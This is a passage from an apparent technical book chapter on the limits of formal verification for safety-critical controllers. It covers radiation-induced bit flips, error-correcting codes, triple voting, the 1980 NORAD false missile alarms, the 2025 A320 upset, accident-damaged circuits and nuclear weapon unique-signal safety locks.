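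A common type of memory cell consists of two small circuits that each hold the other at its present value. *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* (Mayo 2017), a Sandia presentation, describes the two values of a bit as "attractors" of the underlying continuous physics, for example 0 and 5 volts. After a small disturbance, the voltage returns to where it was. If the disturbance exceeds a threshold called the critical charge, the cell settles at the wrong value and stays there until the program next writes to it.

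Suppose that in the toy controller from the previous section, nobody has entered a code, and a particle flips the bit named code from false to true. The next time the sensor reads "flight", the output turns on, unless the session has ended and the controller has cleared the bit, or an error-correcting circuit, if there is one, has restored it. As with the acceptance left over from Monday, the proved property still holds, because code *is* true, whether a neutron or a person with the right code set it.

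### Upsets, pulses and permanent damage

Registers inside a processor consist of flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit, and particles can upset them much as they upset memory. The logic between the flip-flops stores nothing, so a strike there produces a short pulse, which becomes a wrong bit only if a flip-flop captures it. *Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report* (Mutuel, 2016), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists three ways a pulse can disappear. It may fade as it passes through later gates, it may arrive when no flip-flop is taking in a new value (which is more likely if the chip has a slow clock), or another input may make it irrelevant. In the toy controller, for example, a stray pulse on the flight line cannot turn the output on while code is false.

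One particle can also flip several neighboring cells, but how often this happens is hard to measure. The usual test writes known values into a memory, irradiates it and then counts the flipped bits. By then, two particles may have flipped adjacent bits, or one particle may have flipped bits that lie far apart, and the final pattern doesn't show which flips came from the same particle. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) describes a chip that checks itself every 128 clock cycles, so that flips from the same particle show up together.

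A field-programmable chip stores its wiring pattern in memory, so an upset can change the circuit. A proof about the original circuit would then no longer apply to the chip. Custom chips with fixed wiring avoid this problem. *From Routing Delay Shifts to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) examines neutron upsets that change how long signals take to cross a field-programmable chip, and upsets that corrupt data without triggering an error signal.

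Some effects last longer than an upset. A hit on a control register can stop a chip until someone resets it. Latch-up, a short circuit through the chip, continues until the power goes off or the chip burns. Neutrons can also destroy power transistors, and the risk depends heavily on the part. *On the Vulnerability of UMOSFETs in Terrestrial Radiation Environments* (2025) reports tests in which one 60-volt design's susceptibility was about a hundred times the upper limit for another with the same rating. A particle can also leave a memory cell stuck at one value. Rewriting the cell repairs an ordinary upset but not a stuck bit, so a fault model has to treat them differently.

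Most upsets have no visible effect. In *Trikarenos* (2024), Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues tested a processor chip with three cores that vote on their results. In simulation they flipped 100,000 randomly chosen flip-flops, one per run, and 99.1% of the runs ended correctly. In 61.5% of the runs the error never left the register where it began, which suggests that the test program wasn't using that part of the chip. Only 40 runs produced a wrong answer without a crash or other sign of trouble. Mutuel gives a range of 10 to 100 upsets for each functional failure and recommends assuming 10 when there are no better data.

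Such averages are less reassuring for a small weapon controller. It has few idle bits, so an upset is less likely to be harmless. The averages also don't distinguish between a bit in a display counter and the bit that records an accepted code.

### The rate for a 200-bit controller

The expected rate is a product of three numbers:

upsets per hour = particle flux × cross-section per bit × number of bits

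The flux is the number of particles that cross a square centimeter in an hour. The cross-section is the number of upsets divided by the total number of particles per square centimeter. It is measured in units of area, but it is much smaller than the physical cell because most particles pass through harmlessly.

Waiting for natural upsets would take too long, so engineers use a particle beam. JEDEC's *Test Method for Beam Accelerated Soft Error Rate* (2021), part of the semiconductor industry's JESD89 family of standards, sets out the procedure for memories and flip-flops. Rogenmoser and colleagues tested a chip with features as small as about 28 nanometers in a British beam that imitates atmospheric neutrons. In about 39 hours, the chip received as many neutrons as it would in some six million years at sea level. There were 18,786 upsets in its 2,555,904 bits of memory. This gives a cross-section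 of 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit, so roughly one in 200,000 of the neutrons crossing the memory flipped a bit. Their estimate for flip-flops is about the same, with a wider margin of error.

For sea level in New York, JEDEC's reference flux is 12.95 neutrons per square centimeter per hour. For 40,000 feet, Mutuel suggests a rounded-up value of 6,000. A controller with 200 bits of the same kind would therefore have these rates:

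Sea level: 12.95 × 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 200 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, or one upset in about 4 million years

40,000 feet: 6,000 × 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 200 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one upset in about 8,800 years

Manufacturers often give rates in FIT, or failures per billion device-hours. The sea-level figure is 0.028 FIT for this controller, or 140 FIT per million bits. (The conversion factor printed in Mutuel's report is upside down.)

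These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Mutuel's flux for 40,000 feet is about twice what NASA measured in 1997. Both fluxes count only neutrons above 10 million electronvolts, but slower ones can also cause failures. *Thermal Neutron Induced SEUs in the LHC Accelerator Environment* cites tests in which very slow neutrons accounted for up to 59% of the ground-level failure rate of some processors. For a processor at that upper figure, a calculation that omitted them would give less than half the true rate.

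At a rate of one upset in four million years, a controller kept powered at sea level for 30 years would have about a seven-in-a-million chance of at least one upset. That is about 7,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit on a premature detonation. Without other protection, the design meets that limit only if fewer than one in 7,000 upsets leads to a detonation. A controller that is usually switched off is less exposed, since ordinary working memory holds nothing without power.

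Upsets also become more frequent as the number of devices grows. If 6,000 aircraft each carried one such controller and flew continuously at 40,000 feet, one of the controllers would have an upset about every 18 months. Real flight computers have far more than 200 bits, and an upset is suspected of causing an Airbus A320 to pitch down suddenly in October 2025.

The rate also changes with space weather. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research center SIDC, reports that radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level during a solar storm in November 2025. Experts estimated that aircraft memory could have suffered around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte. Even at that rate, the 200-bit controller would average one upset in about 76 years of continuous exposure.

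### Why the background rate does not describe a nuclear burst

The formula works well when particles arrive separately and upsets are independent, but neither condition holds near a nuclear detonation. Field's *Nuclear Weapon Effects on Warship Electronic Equipment* describes an intense pulse of nuclear and electromagnetic radiation at the instant of detonation. Gamma rays knock electrons loose throughout the chip, so unwanted currents can flow in many transistors at once and the supply voltage can drop. Much of the circuit may briefly stop behaving as logic, and many bits may have changed when it recovers.

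An average over a weapon's lifetime would hide this, because a burst might last less than a second in 30 years. The probability of harm must be calculated assuming the burst has happened, just as the one-in-a-million limit for accidents assumes the accident has happened.

Designers therefore treat a nuclear burst as a separate environment. *Nuclear Matters* (2008), a US handbook, lists hardening and redundancy among the ways to survive one. It defines survival as keeping the ability to carry out the mission, which is the "always" half of the requirement. A chip could meet that definition by working correctly after the pulse and still produce a forbidden output during it, so the "never" half needs its own analysis. Mayo proposes simulating the affected part of the circuit as an analog system to find which bits the radiation flips, then adding those flips to a formal model of the rest.

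### Hardened parts

The most direct defense is to make each bit harder to flip. The charge that holds a bit grows with the cell's size and voltage, so the large cells of older designs are more resistant. Sandia National Laboratories' *CMOS7 Radiation-Hardened Technology* (2021) describes a 3.3-volt process with 350-nanometer features, more than ten times the size of those on the 28-nanometer chip. The transistors sit in a thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator, which keeps out much of the charge that a particle releases deeper in the chip and blocks the usual path for latch-up. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services* states that the technology is meant to survive "strategic levels of radiation", which are far more severe than the natural background.

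A smaller cell flips more easily when struck, but it is also a smaller target. Mutuel notes that the error rate per bit seems to have leveled off in the most recent technologies, while the rate per system has kept rising because designers add more memory.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners don't use hardened processors and memories because these are bigger, heavier and slower, and use more power. Sandia's chips are also fairly slow, because their coarse features limit the clock speed, according to Morris Wright and colleagues. A controller with a modest job can accept a slow clock more easily than an airliner's computers can.

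Hardening reduces the upset rate only by the factor by which it reduces the cell's cross-section. If a hardened cell had a hundredth of the cross-section, the 30-year chance of an upset would fall from seven in a million to seven in a hundred million, still well above one in a billion.

### Error-correcting codes

The simplest code adds one bit to each word of memory, chosen so that the number of ones is even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, so the circuit can detect the error but cannot identify which bit to repair.

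The Trikarenos memory adds seven check bits to each 32-bit word, making 39 bits in all. Each check covers a different selection of the bits, arranged so that every bit is in an odd number of checks and no two bits are in exactly the same ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the circuit flips it back. If two bits flip, an even number of checks fail, and at least two must fail because the two bits' patterns differ. The circuit then detects the error but cannot locate it. Seven checks are needed because six would allow only 32 patterns with an odd number of failures, too few for the 38 bits the word would then have, while seven allow 64. If three bits flip, an odd number of checks fail, as with a single flip, so the circuit may flip a fourth bit that was right.

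The 200 bits of the controller fill seven such words. Over 30 years at sea level, each bit has a chance of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ of flipping, and a 39-bit word contains 741 pairs of bits. The chance that separate particles flip two bits of the same word is therefore

7 × 741 × (3.7 × 10⁻⁸)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²

This is about a million times smaller than the chance of one upset in the unprotected controller. It is smaller still if the chip has a scrubber, a circuit that continually reads through the memory and repairs each error before a second one joins it.

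The calculation leaves out single particles that flip two bits of the same word. All 18,786 memory errors in the neutron test affected one bit, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one upset in 6,000 affects two bits of a word. The chance of any upset in the seven words over 30 years is about ten in a million, so double flips by one particle could contribute up to 1.6 in a billion. That is more than 200 times the figure for coincidences, so these double flips may well be the larger risk even though none occurred in the test. Designers can reduce the risk by interleaving, which places the bits of a word apart on the chip. The controller can also stop when it detects a double error, which helps meet the "never" requirement but makes "always" harder to meet.

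Error-correcting memory protects the values stored in it, but Daniels points out that it does not cover upsets in the processor's registers and cache. If the processor computes a wrong result, the memory will store it with matching check bits.

Such a code also cannot handle widespread disturbance. If a burst gave every bit an independent one-in-ten chance of flipping, 91% of the 39-bit words would contain at least two errors. About 76% would contain three or more, which the code cannot reliably detect.

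### Three-way voting

In triple modular redundancy, three channels do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority result. If each channel fails with probability p, independently of the others, the vote fails when exactly two channels fail or when all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001 this is about three in a million, so voting makes a failure more than 300 times less likely. If 1% of channel failures have a common cause that disables all three channels at once, those failures add 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, which is more than three times the contribution of independent failures. The table shows how the two contributions change as the channels improve.

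| Chance that one channel fails | Vote fails through independent failures | Vote fails through common causes (1% of failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 298 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 in a million | 0.1 in a million |

The two contributions are equal when the common-cause share is about 3p. When the channels are already reliable, improving each one further therefore helps much less than the formula for independent failures suggests, and engineers gain more by removing whatever the channels share.

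In the Trikarenos experiments, with voting in place, none of the 34,524 simulated flips inside the three cores caused a failure. After a disagreement, the chip copies the correct state back into all three cores, which takes about 600 clock cycles, or five millionths of a second. Without this step, the first error could remain until a second one occurred. Flips elsewhere on the chip caused 904 failures, and 73% of these came from flips in the interconnect, the shared circuitry that carries data between the cores, the memory and other parts. A separate proton test produced one crash, which Rogenmoser and colleagues attribute to the unprotected debugging module.

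Software can also vote among copies of data. The landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If an upset corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from another. The inverted copy also helps detect a fault that sets a whole area of memory to zero, because the copies would then disagree.

Ordinary background neutrons are a small source of common-cause failures. Mutuel notes that normal atmospheric radiation does not affect several independent pieces of equipment at once, although an extreme solar flare might. A flare can weaken voting even if upsets remain independent. If it makes each channel ten times as likely to fail, the vote becomes about a hundred times as likely to fail, because the vote's failure probability is roughly proportional to the square of each channel's. A nuclear burst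 can disturb all three channels directly. A wrong specification also affects all three, even without radiation, because channels built to it will agree on the wrong answer.

A weapon's designer could require all three channels to agree before an output turns on, rather than just a majority. If each channel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly turning on, the chance that all three do so independently is one in a billion. But if each also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to turn on when it should, the system will fail to work about three times in a thousand, compared with three in a million under majority voting. Neither rule protects against a common cause that wrongly turns on all three channels. If such a cause accounts for 1% of each channel's wrong outputs, it adds ten in a million to the chance that the system wrongly turns on.

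## Hardware faults in service: the NORAD alarms of 1980 and the Airbus A320 upset of 2025

Error-correcting codes and voting help only against faults that the designers planned for. In June 1980 a faulty chip in the US missile warning system put false missile counts into messages, and the system had no check on their content. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down in smooth air, and Airbus withdrew a software version that it considered vulnerable to radiation. No public record shows that anyone formally verified either system as a whole, so neither incident is a case of a failed proof. The two incidents can still suggest what a proof based on the same hardware assumptions would have missed.

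### How zeros became missiles

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, gathered satellite and radar data at its headquarters in Colorado. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command center, that center's backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers. NORAD also sent these command posts continuous test messages to show that the lines were working. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the alarms, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the test messages had the same format as a warning of a real attack, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

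A multiplexer, a small computer that turned NORAD's results into messages, began replacing some zeros with 2s at random, in different fields and for different command posts. Investigators traced the fault to a 74175, a standard chip that stores four bits. The common binary codes for 0 and 2 differ in a single bit (0000 and 0010), so one bad bit could explain the change. Depending on its position, a false 2 could mean two missiles, 200 or 2,000.

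The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes three incidents within ten days. On 28 May, false numbers appeared for six seconds, and nobody acted on them. Early on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then quickly 200. In less than two minutes, the command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Later the display showed 2,020 missiles, and the Pentagon's display began to show 200. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The bomber alert ended 33 minutes after that day's first false number appeared.

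NORAD then installed a software trap to catch the error if it came back. On 6 June its staff ran the computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. They succeeded, but the trap did not immediately identify the error, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown's memorandum gives no reason for the trap's failure. A check written to recognize one day's symptoms can easily miss the same fault when the symptoms change, and these 2s appeared in random places.

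### The missing check on message content

The General Accounting Office (GAO), in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, blamed the false alarms on insufficient software checks of outgoing warning messages. NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending because their own display received its data by another route. It correctly showed no missiles while displays at the other posts showed hundreds.

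Let *computed* be the missile count from NORAD's analysis and *shown* the count on another command post's display. The obvious property is

AG (shown = computed)

A proof about the analysis program could have correctly established that *computed* was 0 on 3 June. Concluding that the display also showed 0 would have required assuming that the multiplexer copied every digit correctly. That day *shown* was 200, but every theorem about the analysis program would still have been true.

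No program can make a broken multiplexer copy digits correctly. A more realistic property requires only that a command post never accept an altered count:

AG (accepted → shown = computed)

If the model lets the multiplexer change a digit, a design that does not check the content violates this property, and a model checker would print a counterexample much like the events of 3 June. The same design passes if the model omits this fault. The published accounts do not reproduce NORAD's specification, but the design behaved as though its designers had never considered that the multiplexer might alter the numbers.

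The repairs included parity checks and a cyclic redundancy check. A parity bit, the single check bit described in the previous section, would catch one false 2 but miss 220, in which two bits have changed. For a cyclic redundancy check, the sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. With a well-chosen divisor, the check detects every error of one or two bits in messages up to a certain length, and nearly all larger errors.

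This check works only if the sender calculates the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part. If the multiplexer had inserted its 2s first and attached the remainder afterwards, the false message would have passed the check. Hart and Goldwater describe the new checks as "end-to-end", which suggests that NORAD's engineers had thought of this.

NORAD also added programs that tracked each message as it was prepared and compared the result with the input, and it gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. According to GAO, the commander of NORAD now had to release every warning message. The simplest change, and perhaps the best, was to remove missile counts from the test messages, so that a wrong digit in one could no longer cause a false report of an attack. If a message with missile counts did go out, an alarm sounded in NORAD's command post.

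None of these measures depends on having found the right chip, which matters because the diagnosis was never quite certain. Ford Aerospace, one of the contractors, concluded that the 74175 had caused the June alarms, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A part with an intermittent fault like this can pass both a factory test and an inspection after an accident, and still fail in service.

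Discarding altered messages can also block true warnings. The satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four command posts, but the other sensors reported only to NORAD, so a broken multiplexer could have caused the other posts to reject true warnings from those sensors during a real attack. The check makes a false alarm less likely, but it cannot supply the correct number. To meet the "always" requirement as well, NORAD needed another working route, and for a time it switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

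### How people recognized the error

Officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No satellite or radar had detected any missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between posts. At one point the Pentagon's display indicated that 220 missiles had all landed already.

Most of these clues existed only because the fault was random. If the chip had sent every post the same believable numbers, the officers would have had only the lack of sensor detections as evidence of a false alarm. Something closer to this happened in November 1979, when data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live system and appeared at several command posts at once. In memoirs quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that the national security adviser was a minute away from calling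 President Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD's officers said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

A specification error is more like the 1979 alarm than the 1980 ones. Every copy of a device shares the error, so no disagreement between displays would reveal it.

Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States had come nowhere near launching nuclear weapons in June 1980, and that the people in the system had done their job. That seems right for those two days. They also asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began just after a burst of false data. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, roughly as long as the alert of 3 June lasted. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan thought the officers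 might have reacted differently during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also thought that officials blamed a 46-cent chip to avoid discussing how they had designed the system.

In terms of the residual-risk formula, the premise that the multiplexer copied digits correctly was false on three occasions, and the risk then depended on the chance that harm would follow. Independent sensors and skeptical officers kept that chance low. A controller inside a weapon may have to make the equivalent decision in a fraction of a second, with no person monitoring it.

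### The A320 upset and the return to earlier software

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancun to Newark when the nose pitched down without a command from the pilots. NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an unofficial copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board's record, gives the altitude loss as about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants, 22 of the 124 people on board, suffered minor injuries. Even in a short drop, people who are not strapped in can hit the ceiling if the aircraft drops faster than they fall. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

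AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the autopilot stayed on throughout and corrected the flight path after four or five seconds. JetBlue traced the pitch-down to one of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control surfaces on the tail and wings, and replaced that computer. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a summary of the American notification by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), adds that the pitch-down probably happened during a switchover between ELACs. This doesn't establish the original cause, because a switchover may go wrong by itself or may be the system's response to an earlier fault.

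On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the ELAC software with the earlier version L103+. European and US regulators made the change mandatory the same day. The European directive required the change before an affected aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that the problem might affect about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only a quick software change, but about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware. By 2 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to CAPA's *Airbus* (2025).

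### What anyone knows about the cause

Airbus told operators that its investigation had found one ELAC model running L104 to be vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, it said, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Its public statement, quoted by AirInsight, said analysis of the event had revealed that "intense solar radiation" may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus has good access to the computers and their software, so its finding that L104 was vulnerable deserves weight, but it has published no evidence that radiation triggered the event on 30 October.

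In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025) of the University of Surrey found the word "intense" puzzling, because radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude. The large solar event of that autumn came almost two weeks later, on 11 November. They did not deny that a particle could have caused the upset. Particles can cause upsets without a solar storm. If each of the 6,000 aircraft in the previous section's example carried a million unprotected bits instead of 200, the fleet would have about nine upsets a day at normal radiation levels. The real computers may be much less sensitive, and error correction would repair most flips.

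In late August 2026 the safety board's record still described the investigation as ongoing and gave no probable cause. The board's preliminary report of January 2026 states that an Airbus assessment identified the ELAC's software design as "a possible contributing factor", and it does not mention radiation. Three passengers have since sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELAC. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, the passengers' lawyers point out that the French bureau mentioned a switchover and not radiation. The omission is weak evidence against radiation, since the bureau was only passing on a short early notification.

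Ryden and Dyer also called the event "uncannily similar" to one in 2008, when a Qantas A330 pitched down off Western Australia, seriously injuring many people. The resemblance adds little support for radiation as the cause in 2025, because Australian investigators found too little evidence to decide whether a particle had triggered the fault in the A330's electronics. They still regarded such particles as a continuing risk to airborne equipment. A flipped bit leaves no mark on the chip, so even a careful investigation may be unable to confirm or rule one out.

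Daniels, who has spent decades developing and checking safety-critical software, offers a guess about why the software version would matter. He suspects that L104 introduced a function whose results the other channels did not cross-check, and that the program lacked protections such as triple copies of critical data. Nobody with access to the code has publicly confirmed this, but it fits the fact that going back to L103+ was an acceptable remedy. Particles flip bits in the hardware at the same rate whichever version is running, so L103+ would be safer only if it handled the flips better or had fewer critical bits to corrupt.

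If Daniels is right, the A320 case differs from NORAD's in an important way. NORAD seems never to have had a check on the missile counts, whereas aviation regulators had published guidance on particle upsets years before, and older functions of the ELAC presumably followed it. One contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, found it astonishing that the developers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

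### How a harmless-looking change can remove protection

Two programs that satisfy the same contract can respond differently to a hardware fault. Suppose a routine should stop after ten steps. One version stops when its counter equals 10, and another when it is 10 or more. On working hardware the counter always passes through 10, so both versions stop at the same moment and satisfy the same contract. Suppose a particle then changes the counter from 9 to 25, which differ in one bit (01001 and 11001). The version that tests for "10 or more" stops at its next test, while the other keeps going. Daniels summarizes aviation guidance that programmers should avoid tests for equality, and this example shows one good reason to follow it.

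Triple copies of data are vulnerable to the same kind of change. If only the program changes its variables, as proofs usually assume, the three copies always agree and the code that compares them never has anything to repair. An engineer who wants to save memory could therefore delete two of the copies and correctly prove that the program's outputs stay the same. A compiler that removes redundant calculations may do the same. Every stage of the refinement proof would succeed, but the program would have lost its protection against hardware faults that corrupt the data.

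No public evidence suggests that this happened to L104, and a new function that never had protection is a simpler explanation. But that function would also have passed a proof against the same specification, unless the specification required correct behavior after a bit flip and the model allowed bit flips. If the model lets one stored copy change at any moment, the version with three copies still produces the right output, but the checker finds a counterexample for the version with one copy.

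## Fire, crushing and lightning: when circuits stop behaving as logic

A flipped bit leaves the rest of the chip working as designed. If a particle sets the toy controller's code bit to true, the controller enters a state its model contains, but by a step the model forbids. An accident can change the circuit itself. Fire chars insulation and melts solder, so wires the designers kept apart may touch while others come loose. Crushing can do the same in an instant, and lightning can drive current through parts that normally carry none. Heat spreads, so it can damage all three channels of a voting system and the voter too.

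Suppose a crushed circuit board presses the toy controller's output wire against its 5-volt supply. When the logic correctly computes "off", it pulls the wire toward 0 volts while the supply pulls it toward 5. The voltage may settle anywhere between, so the output may turn on. The proof covers the value the logic computes, and it applies to the output only if the wire carries that same value. The model cannot represent this outcome because it contains no such connection and no voltage between "off" and "on".

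In *Leveraging Formal Methods and Confronting Complexity for Digital System Reliability and Security* (2011), a set of conference slides, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories describe their models of digital logic as very accurate as long as the circuit behaves digitally and its inputs stay within their expected range. They say formal verification leaves out abnormal external inputs and circuits that stop behaving digitally in extreme environments, and that properties related to extreme environments are hard to model and verify. Ruthruff, Armstrong and colleagues add in *Leveraging Formal Methods and Fuzzing to Verify Security and Reliability Properties* (2012) that engineers often build the formal model separately from the design, so it may be inaccurate even for a device that is working properly.

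### What engineers once assumed about accidents

Weapon designers made a similar mistake long before they used formal proofs. According to Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (1998), early analysts expected a fire to break the circuits by melting soldered joints, and a short circuit to ground to disable the weapon. They put these assumptions into elaborate computer models and made increasingly sophisticated calculations of the probability of an accidental detonation, but some of the assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit could spread the damage and make the weapon's behavior harder to predict, rather than disable it.

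*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes later tests confirming that cables, circuit boards and switches behaved unpredictably under accident conditions and could conduct electricity where designers had relied on them to block it. Donnell concludes that hardware may not keep a weapon safe in an accident unless engineers specifically designed it to withstand one.

Two accidents in the 1960s show the conditions designers had to deal with. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it, one with its parachute open. An accidental fall is physically much like a deliberate release, so a sensor in a falling bomb can correctly report a flight-like condition. A proof that the controller responds properly to its sensors does not protect against this, because the reading is true. In December 1964 a B-58 slid off an icy taxiway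 in Indiana, struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire, and parts of its five weapons burned. Donnell concludes that engineers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity to occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order.

None of 32 US nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980 caused a nuclear detonation. Even if all 32 had been equally severe tests of the same design, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a detonation per accident is below about 9%. That bound is far above the one-in-a-million limit.

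### Why a circuit may not decide in time

Intermediate voltages can also cause trouble in a healthy circuit. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input can vary continuously. The name comes from the story of Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

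Suppose a circuit reads a sensor wire whose voltage v can be anything from 0 to 5 volts, and must set its output to either 0 or 5 volts within t seconds. Let D(v) be the output voltage after t seconds. Inputs of 0 and 5 volts are unambiguous, so D(0) = 0 and D(5) = 5. In all known physics, the later state of a device depends continuously on its earlier state, so D cannot jump from 0 to 5. Some input must therefore give an output of exactly 2.5 volts, and a small range of inputs around it must give outputs close to 2.5. A later deadline narrows this range but never removes it.

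Lamport considers the obvious remedies, but neither works. A circuit designed to default to 0 when it is undecided must first detect that it is undecided, which is the same problem. Random noise will tip a balanced circuit one way or the other, but it is just as likely to push an unbalanced one into balance.

An intermediate voltage is dangerous because one circuit may read it as 0 and another as 1. If the toy controller's flight signal sits at 2.5 volts, one gate may read it as true and turn the output on, while another reads it as false and signals that the device is safe. The model gives flight a single value in each state, so the proof does not cover this disagreement.

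Computer designers mostly solve the problem by waiting. According to Lamport, the probability that a well-designed circuit remains undecided falls exponentially with time. If it halved every tenth of a nanosecond, waiting three more nanoseconds would make it about a billion times smaller. Inside a chip, the clock also helps, because circuits read a register only after its value has had time to settle. Mayo therefore considers the principle negligible for purely digital devices but important wherever a device meets a continuous or unsynchronized process, such as a sensor.

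An accident can undermine both defenses. The calculation of how long to wait assumes that the transistors work at their normal speed and voltage, but an overheated chip with a failing power supply may settle far more slowly. A half-made connection could also hold an input near the midpoint between 0 and 1 for seconds, so that the circuit has to resolve an ambiguous voltage at every tick of the clock.

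### A thermostat that tolerates indecision

Designers who cannot rule out indecision can sometimes make it harmless. Mayo's example is a thermostat, which is also the subject of *Theorem-Proving Analysis of Digital Control Logic Interacting with Continuous Dynamics* (2015). At regular intervals, the thermostat measures how much warmer an object is than its surroundings. If this difference is below a target T\*, the thermostat adds a pulse of heat that raises it by H. Between measurements, the difference shrinks by a fixed proportion. When the difference is within a small distance ε of the target, the thermostat may fail to decide and may then deliver any fraction of a pulse.

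Mayo proves that a temperature that starts between A and B stays between them if three conditions hold, where α measures how fast the object cools:

A ≤ (T\* − ε)e^(−α)

A ≤ H / (e^α − 1)

B ≥ T\* + ε + H

The proof divides the possible temperatures into cases. An object at T\* − ε or warmer needs no heat, because it can cool only to (T\* − ε)e^(−α) by the next measurement. A colder object always gets a full pulse, and the second condition ensures the pulse offsets the cooling. At the upper end, an object at T\* + ε or below can gain at most H, and a warmer one gets no heat.

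Suppose the target is 20 degrees above the surroundings, a pulse adds 4 degrees, the object loses 10% of its excess heat per interval, and ε is half a degree. The temperature then stays between 17.55 and 24.5 degrees above the surroundings. A thermostat that always decided perfectly would keep it between 18 and 24, so indecision widens the range by about half a degree at each end. The proof, which Mayo's team checked in Coq, doesn't require the thermostat to reach a decision, because near the target a full pulse, no pulse, and anything in between are all acceptable.

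Lamport's example of a car at a railroad crossing has no such tolerance. A driver can safely cross if the car arrives long before the train, and can safely wait if it arrives after the train. If the car's position depends continuously on when it arrives, some arrival times leave it on the track when the train comes. A crossing gate makes this less likely, but a hesitating driver can still end up on the track.

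A weapon controller is like the crossing if a half-on output, or circuits reading the same half voltage differently, can be worse than a clear on or off. A proof like the thermostat's then fails because it requires the intermediate action to be harmless. Designers can make these in-between states very unlikely in a healthy circuit, but for accidents they need protection that does not depend on the circuit's output being correct.

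### Keeping energy away from the critical parts

The published principles of US weapon safety provide protection of this kind. The first, isolation, puts a barrier between the parts essential to a detonation and any energy that could set them off. As long as the barrier holds, no output from a burning controller can get past it, whatever the controller computes.

Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier would make a weapon completely safe but also useless, because some energy must enter for an intended detonation. The barrier therefore includes a lock that opens only for a particular signal. In 1998 these locks were all mechanical, because engineers could better predict how mechanical parts would behave in an accident than how electronics would.

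The second principle, incompatibility, requires the signal that opens the lock to be one that an accident will not produce by chance. A steady voltage would be a poor choice, because burned wiring can easily connect ordinary aircraft power to the wrong terminals. Designers instead use a long sequence of two kinds of event, such as two kinds of electrical pulse. The lock checks the events one at a time and jams in a safe condition if any of them is wrong.

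*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) explains why a long sequence does not by itself make an accidental match unlikely. If an accident generated pulses like tosses of a fair coin, the chance of matching a particular sequence of 20 would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. But in damaged equipment, the layout of a circuit board, the order of wires in a cable and the programs in a computer all make some responses more likely than others, and engineers cannot practically find out which. A loose wire might send the same pulse over and over. If the correct sequence were 20 identical pulses, that fault would match it every time.

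The designers therefore choose a sequence that mixes changes and repetitions irregularly. They want random pulses to be the worst case, so that any tendency toward regularity makes a match less likely. This is more careful than assuming that accidents are random, because the designers do not need to know how the equipment will malfunction.

### What this takes off the proof

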